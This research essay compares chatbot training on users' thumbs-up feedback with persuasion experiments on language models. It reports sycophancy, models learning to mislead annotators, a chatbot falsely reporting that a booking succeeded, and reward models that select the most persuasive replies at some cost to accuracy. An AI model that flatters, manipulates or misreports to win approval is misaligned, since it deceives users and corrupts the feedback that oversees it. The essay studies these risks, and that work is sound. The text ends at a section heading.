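# Thumbs-up feedback from chatbot users as a training reward, compared with persuasion experiments

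## Rating AI answers and being persuaded by them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. A program that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, using human judgements of its answers to determine which kinds of answer become more common. Developers typically pay crowd-workers for these judgements. They can also gather them very cheaply from the public, because many chatbots display a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. People who press these buttons are doing something different from paid judges, and in some respects they may be closer to the volunteers in experiments that measure how far a conversation with an AI changes a person's opinions.

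An *annotator* is someone a developer pays to judge AI answers by written guidelines. An *end user* is someone who uses a released chatbot for their own purposes, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula or thinking through how to vote. If they press thumbs-up along the way, that reaction counts as *user feedback*. A *participant* in a persuasion experiment also talks with a chatbot, usually for a fee, but the researchers mainly want to know whether the participant's opinion on some question changes, rather than whether the participant liked the answers. They ask for that opinion after the conversation, and often before it as well.

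*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as changing a person's beliefs or opinions about a particular matter. People who think well of a message are often the ones it persuades, but according to research reviewed in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, raising people's opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitude to its subject. A thumbs-up and a changed mind are therefore separate measurements, and it is unclear how far the conditions that produce one also produce the other.

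### How human judgements train a chatbot

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) outlines the procedure. To illustrate its parts with a single annotation task, suppose the question is which country produced the most rice in 2020.

1. The developer has the chatbot answer the question more than once. One answer names China in a short sentence. Another names India and adds a confident reference to official statistics.
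2. An annotator reads both answers and marks the better one. China is correct, so a careful annotator marks the short answer. The developer stores the question, the two answers and the choice.
3. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number. The number is higher for answers of the kind that annotators chose.
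4. The chatbot produces fresh answers to many other questions, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the *reward signal*, the quantity that training pushes the chatbot to increase.

Training generates more answers than people could read, so a reward model serves as a rough substitute for human raters. Sharma and colleagues cite one with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that drew on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. It predicted the human choice in about 72% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using the same data, Sharma and colleagues built a simple statistical model that was almost as accurate, at 71.3%. Its only inputs were the differences between two answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness.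 A reward model can thus learn to favor any quality that regularly wins comparisons, even if no guideline requires it. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched the comparisons for signs of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

Annotators are not necessarily experts. Those in these datasets were crowd-workers, and Sharma and colleagues called for training methods that go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings". Some newer methods replace part of the human labour with judgements from another AI model. When end users provide the feedback, their button presses replace the annotators' marks at the second step. Converting presses into scores requires its own mathematics, but the later steps have the same purpose.

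A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In *best-of-N sampling*, the chatbot drafts N answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside list something similar among the reasons AI might become more persuasive than people. They say that a system that drafts many replies and sends the one most likely to convince has the equivalent of a team of speechwriters.

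### How a persuasion experiment works

The simplest persuasion experiment needs one message and one question. Hackenburg, Tappin, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, recruited 25,982 US adults online and divided them at random into three groups. One group read a persuasive message of 150 to 250 words by a language model. Another read a message of the same length by human researchers, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then stated how far they agreed with a policy position. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

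effect = average agreement among those who read a message − average agreement in the control group

Random assignment should give the groups similar views at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the message. If readers average 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group averages 52, the message moved opinion by 6 points. *Attitude change* here means this average difference, and an individual reader may have moved a long way or not at all.

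Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion through a conversation with AI instead of a message. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, and *Science* published their work in December 2025. Its three studies covered 19 language models and 707 political issue stances. They had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one study. Hackenburg and colleagues report 42,357 distinct individuals, all adults in the UK whom the team recruited through the survey platform Prolific.

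Each participant first rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, and others to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. The chatbot was also given one of eight strategies at random, such as supplying facts and evidence, telling stories, or appealing to the participant's moral values. The simplest strategy was an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations could last from 2 to 10 turns. Participants earned a fixed fee and could stop after the second turn without losing it, but the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards participants answered the same questions again, and the researchers compared the groups' average final ratings, using the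 first ratings to make the estimate more precise.

Across the conditions the team tested, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group, and by 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. By comparison, professionally produced video advertisements on policy issues typically shift opinion by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

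Conversations also persuaded people more than static messages did. A static 200-word message by OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on contested issues in the United States, in which messages that drew people into an exchange were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger and therefore better able to detect a difference of three or four points, but the two teams also used different issues and forms of interaction, so sample size may not fully explain the different results.

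Tailoring the chatbot's case to the listener had little effect in these experiments. Giving the model the participant's initial attitude, and in some conditions also their age, ideology and party, added 0.43 points on average. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence helped more. Those conversations moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

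A language model with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% of them accurate. On a test sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to use facts, 56% of its claims were accurate in one study, compared with 70% under the other strategies. In a later study, the shares were 72% and 82%. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, given the model, the instructions and the training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points. Those conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition.

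This does not mean that false claims are what persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The likelier explanation, which the researchers favour, is that errors are a by-product of filling a conversation with claims. If so, using persuasion as a training target would still produce errors, even if nobody wanted them.

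A month after the first study, the team questioned participants again and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion from talking with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained. The participants were a convenience sample, meaning whoever signed up, but the results were substantively the same when the team weighted the key analyses to match the UK census by age, sex and education.

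Participants' beliefs about the chatbot also affect how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 people in the United States hold a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected the misconception in every condition, but a short warning that the model was biased against the participant's own party reduced the correction by 28%.

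Later experiments set AI against human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people across four experiments. Their control group also chatted with an AI, on a neutral subject, so that the comparison isolates persuasion from the mere experience of chatting. In the experiments on political attitudes the human persuaders fell short of AI in every category:

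| Human persuaders | Effect against control group (points) | Further effect of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd-workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd-workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching on the AI that had beaten them reduced the AI's advantage but did not eliminate it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This fits the earlier finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims.

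In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

In the same paper's longer follow-up, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining effect is small, but it is relevant to a persistent worry about all such studies, that participants report a change of mind because they guess the researchers want one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an answer given to please the researchers would be unlikely to last for months.

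Participants also rated their conversation partners, so approval and persuasion can be compared in one dataset. Holding the AI to human length and speed made it less persuasive and lowered its ratings, especially for the strength of its arguments and how much participants felt they had learned. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to the sense that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. These results show that listeners' good opinion of a conversation is a weak check on its truth. However, the ratings are not thumbs-ups from everyday use, and a correlation across conversations does not show that being persuaded causes the higher rating.

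### Attitude change as a reward

A persuasion experiment produces many conversations with a human response attached to each, which is the kind of data needed to train a reward model. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o from their first study and trained a version of the same model to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the participant's opinion would shift. This reward model learned which replies tend to precede a change of mind, without using annotators' choices between pairs of answers.

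They then used the reward model for best-of-N sampling. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the final study), the reward model scored each one, and the participant saw the reply with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3, an increase of nearly a third. The smallest model in that test, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that is far larger and more expensive to run.

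The gain for commercial models was much smaller, about 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. That figure averages one study with no detectable gain and another with a gain of 0.80. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models, after heavy training by their developers, draft similar replies, which leaves a reward model less to choose from. They also regard their procedure as a lower bound, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasive strategy, and candidates with different strategies would have varied more.

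The team also trained the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This worked less well than selection by the reward model, and the gain of 0.26 points was not statistically significant. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, while selection lowered it by 2.22. Selection also added about one checkable claim per conversation, although the reward model's only target was the shift in opinion.

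Sorting drafts is a mild form of optimisation because it leaves the chatbot unchanged, and the reward model can only pick from the replies the chatbot produces. Reinforcement learning, the fourth step in the rice example, changes the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with attitude change as the reward, so we can't tell from their figures how much such training would shift attitudes. They did show that a reward model can learn to predict influence from ordinary text conversations, and that choosing replies by its predictions changes people's attitudes more, at least when the chatbot already has instructions to persuade.

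A developer who trains on user feedback isn't trying to persuade users and measures their approval instead of attitude change. The claim examined here is that users nonetheless give this feedback under conditions closer to a persuasion experiment than to paid annotation, because they talk with the model over several turns, often bring their own opinions, and have no training in judging answers. If so, training on their approval could reward a chatbot for influencing them, even though the developer didn't intend it.

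## How closely everyday chat resembles a persuasion experiment

The case for comparing user feedback with a persuasion experiment rests on five premises: the user judging an answer has no training or guidelines; they judge it after several turns of conversation; the subject is often a matter of opinion; the model is talking to the user, so it can draw on the views they reveal; and nobody asks the user to aim for accuracy. The evidence for these premises is uneven, and some also apply to certain kinds of annotation.

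### One answer and three readers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether rent control, a legal limit on what landlords can charge, makes a city more affordable. The chatbot replies that rent control protects tenants who already have a lease but can discourage landlords from renting out homes, so the city would also need to build more.

An annotator sees this answer as one item in a queue of work. Somebody else wrote the question, and the annotator compares the answer with others, using written instructions on what makes one better. The annotator may have strong opinions about landlords, but the answer was not addressed to them. They look for errors, find the answer more balanced than one with a promise of cheap housing for everyone, and rank it first.

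A participant in a persuasion experiment rates the statement "the government should cap rents" at 70 out of 100, then talks to a chatbot that the researchers have instructed to argue against caps. The chatbot's fourth message is the same answer. The participant may find it tedious, but the researchers mainly want to see how the participant rates the statement after the chat. If the second rating is 64, the participant has moved 6 points towards the chatbot's side.

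An end user has written three messages about a landlord who wants 15% more rent, and has said that only a legal cap will stop such landlords. The chatbot's answer partly disagrees. The user might press thumbs-down, argue back, or accept the point and press thumbs-up because the explanation was clear, but most likely they will press neither button. A reply that took the tenant's side might have had a better chance of a thumbs-up, and the developer could not tell from the rating alone which reply was more accurate.

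| | Annotator | Persuasion participant | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Screening and written guidelines | None | None |
| Conversation before the judgement | Often none, though some annotators chat with the model | Usually several turns, sometimes one message | Anything from none to dozens of turns |
| Topic | Requests that the developer supplies | An issue that the researchers choose | Whatever the user brings, mostly practical |
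| Person the model addresses | Usually somebody else | The participant | The user |
| Question for the judge | Which answer is better by these criteria? | How far do you agree with this claim? | None beyond the button itself |
| People who respond | Those with the assignment | Those who complete the study | A small minority who choose to |
| Model's instructions | To help | To persuade | To help |

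### Training and guidelines

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI recruited contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, then tested them to choose annotators for its early work on following instructions. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. OpenAI preferred candidates whose flags and rankings matched the researchers' own at least 75% of the time and whose written replies averaged 6 out of 7, but it didn't apply these thresholds strictly.

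The contractors worked from written instructions that changed during the project. The version for the final evaluations of the model defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, contractors were to favour an answer that rejected the premise over one that called the matter unclear. Truth and harmlessness came before helpfulness for most tasks, but a much more helpful answer could rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. The contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers, with ties encouraged.

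Annotators differ from users more in how they are selected and instructed than in how much they know about the subject of an answer. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who completed a survey about themselves, most were under 35 and about nine in ten had a degree, but only 17% were American, while Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each. A graduate in Manila has no particular reason to know more about rents in San Francisco than a tenant there.

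Developers still use this arrangement. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta criticize conventional training for relying on expert annotators who follow predefined guidelines. They argue that annotators apply priorities chosen by researchers, while real users have their own goals and values. They therefore see the absence of guidelines as a reason to listen to users.

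The argument has some force, because a user knows things about their own request that an outsider can't see. OpenAI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to measure satisfaction for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They asked three in-house annotators to judge from users' next messages whether each user seemed pleased with the answer. The annotators did not see the answer, partly because judging one can require a specialist. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If outsiders can barely tell whether a user was satisfied, asking the user directly makes sense. But the tenant can know whether an explanation was useful without knowing whether its claims about the housing market are true, and guidelines on truthfulness are meant to secure this second kind of judgement.

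Neither persuasion participants nor end users receive guidelines for judging answers. This differs from paid annotation, though Ouyang and colleagues' survey suggests the difference is smaller than the word "untrained" implies.

### How much conversation comes first

According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two widely used public chat collections, have only two turns, apparently one message and one reply. WildChat's conversations come from people who agreed to share them in return for using a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. *ThoughtTrace* introduces a newer dataset with a median of 8 turns and argues that real use is moving towards longer exchanges.

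Other sources report longer conversations on average. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted the chatbot answers that a user replied to, and found an average of 3.3 per conversation in WildChat and 6.9 in ShareChat, a set of conversations that users had chosen to publish. They left out conversations in which the user never replied, so their averages can't show how common single exchanges are. People may also be more likely to publish long conversations than short ones.

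Conversation length also depends on the product's purpose. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) examines a customer-service chatbot in which 24.3% of conversations contained a single customer message, and the median was three. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports an average of 5.7 turns per conversation in Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers.

These figures are for conversations, but a thumbs-up applies to a single answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 conversations have one answer each and the other 40 have five. Of the 260 answers, 160 (62%) come after at least one earlier exchange, even though most of the conversations are single exchanges. The true proportion depends on the length of the longer conversations and on when people tend to press the button, but the share of short chats alone understates how often users judge an answer after some earlier conversation.

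Conversation length also varies with the subject. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat data, gives an average of 3.13 turns for tutoring and for health, fitness and self-care, and 2.96 for relationships and personal reflection. Tasks with a single output are shorter, averaging 1.35 turns for translation and 1.08 for image requests. All of these are well below the average of seven turns in the British persuasion experiments.

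People recruited for studies also have conversations of several turns, however. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowd-workers chat with a model and choose between two replies as the conversation went on. In PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, participants converse with language models and score their replies. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) finds 1,283 PRISM conversations in which the participant wrote at least five messages. A developer can therefore pay for judgements from people in the middle of a conversation and does not need to rely on the thumbs-up button.

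Persuasion also doesn't require a long exchange, since single messages in the British experiments changed opinions, though less than conversations did. It is probably better to treat additional turns as strengthening influence than as what makes a setting persuasive.

### What people use chatbots for

Persuasion researchers choose issues on which people disagree, but chatbot users mostly ask for help with other things. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and used language models to sort the messages so that no person read them. Practical guidance made up roughly 29% of use throughout. By the end of the period, writing and seeking information each accounted for about 24%, technical help for around 5%, and images and other media for just over 7%. Over the whole period, 4.2% of messages concerned computer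 programming and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

The mix of topics is different on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 and found that around 40% were about software development. Subjects that involve personal values made up a smaller share.

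Neither source suggests that a typical chatbot conversation is an argument about politics or morals, but neither shows how rare such conversations are. None of the 24 categories in the ChatGPT study isolates politics or opinion. A request to argue that the national debt is important counts as writing, and a question about conflicts in the Middle East counts as seeking information. If the user who asks about rent control wants facts, the conversation would probably go into the same category as a question about the date of a football final. The 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection is therefore not an upper limit on conversations that involve opinions. Even 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day, since ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025.

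Use is becoming less technical and less work-related. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while technical help fell from 12% to around 5% of use. Messages in which the user expressed something without asking for information or a task rose from just under 8% to 13.8%. This category includes greetings and remarks about the user's day, so it isn't a measure of opinion. The analysis of WildChat also describes a growing share of conversational, reflective and personal topics in Australia.

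Practical use offers some protection against influence because users can check the chatbot's answers against results. A spreadsheet formula either produces the right total or it doesn't, however charming the chatbot is. Chatterji and colleagues provide weak evidence for this protection. They used a language model to judge from users' next messages whether they seemed pleased. The ratio of pleased to displeased users was above 7 for self-expression (chitchat, personal reflection and role play), but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Users may complain more where failure is obvious, but the chatbot may also have simply been worse at those tasks. In addition, the language model's judgments agreed only slightly with those of human judges.

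"Practical" also covers many requests where the user can't check the answer at the time. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, and a student learning a subject from the chatbot has trouble spotting mistakes in its explanations. It takes months to find out whether a weight-loss plan works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, say that one reason users' ratings can be exploited is that users give them before seeing the consequences. They add that users don't see everything a chatbot does. If a chatbot tries to book a flight, fails, and reports success, the user may press thumbs-up before discovering that there is no ticket.

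The relevant distinction is whether users can test an answer before they rate it. They can't test opinions, or a lot of advice and teaching. The sources available so far don't report how common such untestable answers are, but they are certainly more common than conversations about contested issues.

### The judge as the person addressed

An annotator usually judges a conversation they weren't part of. OpenAI's guidelines tried to bring annotators closer to the user's position by having them ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Still, an annotator is only imagining being the tenant. If the chatbot flatters the tenant's view and the annotator doesn't share it, the annotator has no personal reason to be pleased and may notice the flattery more easily.

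The chatbot user, by contrast, both expresses the views and judges the response. Some users do so explicitly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that in conversations where Claude acted as a moral judge, users repeatedly asked "am I wrong" and "do you agree", sometimes about partners and relatives and sometimes about public figures or institutions. Severe cases of users handing moral judgement to the AI occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they show how plainly a user can tell the model which answer they are hoping for.

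Others reveal a view through the wording of a question. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulated settings, the chatbot inferred users' opinions from their questions about politicised topics. "Why do landlords hate rent control so much?" and "Why do cities keep trying rent control when it fails?" both request information, but a reader could easily guess how each writer would vote. A longer conversation can provide more evidence of a user's views. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* follows 187 commercial chats with at least five user messages, and measures what fraction of the user's distinct content words has appeared by each point. The median was 24.5% after one message and 86.8% after five. These figures measure vocabulary rather than opinion, but they show that much of what users say in such chats comes after their opening request.

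Like chatbot users, participants in persuasion experiments are the people the model addresses, and in some experiments the researchers told the model the participants' views. In this respect, everyday chat is clearly closer to a persuasion experiment than to ordinary annotation. PRISM falls between the two, because the person who scores the replies also wrote the messages.

Everyday chat differs from a persuasion experiment in what the model can do with information about the user. In an experiment, the researchers choose the side that the chatbot must defend. A chatbot instructed to oppose rent caps can't succeed by agreeing with a participant who supports them. It has to argue, and knowing the participant's attitude and background helped it very little in the British experiments. A chatbot in everyday use has no assigned side, so it can adopt the user's without having to argue. The small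 benefit of tailoring in persuasion experiments is therefore weak evidence of how useful the same information would be for winning approval.

### Whether anyone asks for accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators labeling OpenAI's training data were told to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. Only in the final evaluations did truthfulness and harmlessness come ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Annotation of this kind is therefore a less strict standard of comparison than the published guidelines first suggest.

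Models can also mislead annotators. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others (2024) in which RLHF taught models to get annotators to give incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. Telling annotators to value the truth helps only if they can recognise it. Accuracy does not depend on annotators alone, however, because, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues note, developers now supplement human judgements with training data that AI models generate from written specifications of good behaviour.

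Participants in persuasion experiments aren't told to check the chatbot's facts, and they rarely notice its errors. Chatbot users also aren't told what standard to apply when they give a thumbs-up, so one may press the button because the answer is correct and another because it is kind.

Still, some users care about accuracy without being told to. Biswas and Lin found that in 28.7% of 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A tenant who asks "which studies are you relying on?" or says that rents in their city fell after the cap came in would count. The rate was 30.3% for the published conversations in ShareChat and 25.2% for WildChat.

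This rate of scrutiny is higher than one would expect from passive listeners, but the evidence has several limits. Biswas and Lin counted only answers that received a reply, and they used a language model to sort the replies. One person reviewed 200 cases of each type and agreed with 89% of the labels for checking and 92% for challenging, but did not measure how many such replies the model had missed. A challenge can also be wrong. If the tenant who objects is defending a mistaken belief, a chatbot that gives way becomes less accurate.

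Chatbots often give users little they could use to check an answer. In the same data, 31.9% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. Much of the checking consists of asking the chatbot that made the claim whether it is sure. The transcripts don't show who looked the matter up elsewhere, so the amount of outside checking is unknown. It is also unknown whether the people who check are the same people who press thumbs-up.

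### Who presses the button

Nearly all the evidence above concerns users in general, but training on user feedback draws on a much smaller group. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that users of the chat tool for developers clicked a thumb button on about 200 answers (0.6% of turns), in roughly 2% of conversations. Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot were rarer still, at about 0.1% of messages.

Chatbot feedback comes only from users who choose to give it, whereas annotators rate the items they receive, and researchers in a persuasion experiment ask everyone for a final opinion, including people who found the conversation boring. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the users who give feedback are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and a simple average of their ratings can differ from a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points.

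For example, suppose 1,000 people receive the answer about rent control. One hundred are delighted, 800 find it good enough and 100 are annoyed. If a tenth of the delighted and a tenth of the annoyed press a button, and nobody else does, the developer receives 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. The approval rate is 50%, although 900 of the 1,000 readers had no complaint. In the paper's own tests, which used simulated feedback, the simple average was wrong by 25 to 43 points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but to use it, a developer would need prior estimates of how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond.

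The direction of the bias may depend on the product. Among roughly 60,000 ratings that Chatterji and colleagues linked to a later message in the same ChatGPT conversation, 86% were thumbs-up. That sample excludes thumbs-down ratings from users who then left the conversation, so the true share of thumbs-up ratings could be lower.

Self-selection affects topics as well as moods, which matters for the comparison with persuasion. Han and colleagues observed that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding, and that users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Users have feelings about these subjects, and few answers are demonstrably right. Judging by the hearts, opinion-laden and personal conversations could make up a larger share of the feedback than of ordinary use. The pattern may not carry over to thumbs, since a heart is more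 affectionate and a programmer whose code works might well prefer a thumbs-up. The users who give feedback can also change over time, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues offer as one possible explanation for a trend they found in Claude's feedback data.

Self-selection also removes the random assignment that makes a persuasion experiment informative. When a user who supports rent caps presses thumbs-up after a chat about them, the developer can't tell whether the chatbot affected the user's view. Users also choose the subject, and someone in a dispute with a landlord probably holds firmer views about rents than a participant who first heard of the issue a minute ago. Those firmer views could make the user harder to persuade but easier to please by agreeing.

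The large effects in the experiments came from chatbots that researchers had told to persuade. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, so those effects are not estimates of how far everyday conversations move opinion. This difference is a weaker objection to the claim about training, because that claim concerns the conditions under which people judge. Any pressure to influence them would come from the reward, after many rounds of training, and no one would need to write it into an instruction.

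### Which premises hold

In nearly all user feedback, users judge without training or guidelines, and the model is addressing the person who judges it. Being addressed by the model is the clearer difference from ordinary annotation, since annotators are often not experts either. Nobody asks users to aim at accuracy, but this contrast with annotators is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and a fair number of users check or dispute answers unprompted.

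Users judge the chatbot after several turns in some conversations, especially those about learning, health and relationships, but many conversations end after one reply. Most chatbot use is practical, so the topic is not often a matter of opinion, although the share of conversations that involve opinion is unknown. That share may be higher among the few answers that users react to. Those exchanges most closely resemble a persuasion experiment, except that the chatbot is free to take the user's side.

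## What users approve of when a chatbot agrees with or influences them

A chatbot that is free to take the user's side can earn a thumbs-up without changing the user's mind. The tenant from the earlier example, who says that only a legal cap will stop landlords like theirs, might rate that belief at 80 out of 100. In one conversation, the chatbot agrees and compliments the tenant on seeing the problem so clearly. In another, it explains how caps can discourage building, and the tenant's rating drops to 65. In a third, it works out how much notice the landlord must give before raising the rent, and the rating stays at 80. Each conversation could end with a thumbs-up, in which case all three would look the same in the developer's records.

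Anyone can detect agreement by comparing the chatbot's answer with the user's messages. To detect attitude change, researchers have to ask for the user's opinion. Often only the user knows whether the chatbot helped with their task. All three can occur in one conversation. For example, a chatbot might agree with a tenant that the landlord is behaving badly, draft a useful letter of complaint, and leave the tenant less willing to compromise.

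Researchers running a persuasion experiment would score only the drop in the tenant's rating of rent caps from 80 to 65, since they would ignore compliments and practical help that didn't change the rating. If they had told the chatbot to oppose rent caps but it agreed with the tenant and raised the rating to 90, they would record a 10-point change in the wrong direction.

Such an experiment can detect a strengthened view when the chatbot is assigned the side the participant already holds. But a participant who starts at 95 can rise only 5 points, and a rating of agreement doesn't measure how sure people are or what they are prepared to do. The tenant might stay at 80 and still turn down an offer from the landlord that they would have accepted the day before. Researchers who study agreeable chatbots therefore often ask about confidence and intended behaviour as well as opinion.

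### How agreement can strengthen a belief

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers an explanation for why agreement can affect a user who already holds the view, without assuming the user is gullible or vain. Its mathematical model describes a person who weighs evidence correctly but is mistaken about where the evidence comes from.

For example, suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule that generates numbers. It might generate only even numbers or any whole number, and the user thinks the two equally likely but mentions the even-number rule as a guess. The user then asks the chatbot for an example and gets an even number. The even-number rule always produces one, while the any-number rule produces one half of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the user should now believe the guess with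 probability

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

A second even number raises this to 0.80 and a third to 0.89. The calculation is correct if the examples are a random sample of what the real rule produces. But if the chatbot picks examples to suit the user's guess, it will offer even numbers whichever rule is true, so the examples carry no information and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. If the any-number rule were true, three random examples would include at least one odd number seven times out of eight, which would refute the guess.

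The researchers tested this prediction with people who talked to chatbots. They could not distinguish the effects of an unmodified GPT model from those of a chatbot told to supply confirming evidence. Among the 105 people who used the unmodified model, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. This is a small effect (0.24 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.43), and individuals varied a great deal. In another condition, the chatbot gave random examples of the true rule, so participants saw numbers that contradicted their guesses.

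A chatbot could do the same with political evidence. If it gives the tenant five accurate studies that favour rent caps and leaves out the rest, the tenant has good reason to become more confident, unless they realise that the chatbot chose the studies to match their opinion. The United Nations University describes a related model in which validation makes the user bolder, the user proposes a more extreme version of the idea, the chatbot validates that too, and the cycle repeats. Even an ideal reasoner can become badly overconfident in this model. The model shows that such a spiral is possible but doesn't measure how often real users enter one.

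### Agreement in annotators' choices

The first evidence that people reward agreement came from paid annotation. In a 2023 study of comparisons between answers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthful answers also had an advantage. But when choosing between a correct answer and a well-written one that endorsed a user's misconception, people sometimes preferred the second.

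Those judges had chatted with the model themselves, but they were paid crowd-workers, so the preference for agreement isn't unique to thumbs-up feedback. Users differ in that they usually care about the subject they're discussing, and real ratings from Claude users offer some evidence of what they approve of.

### Thumbs-up ratings on Claude

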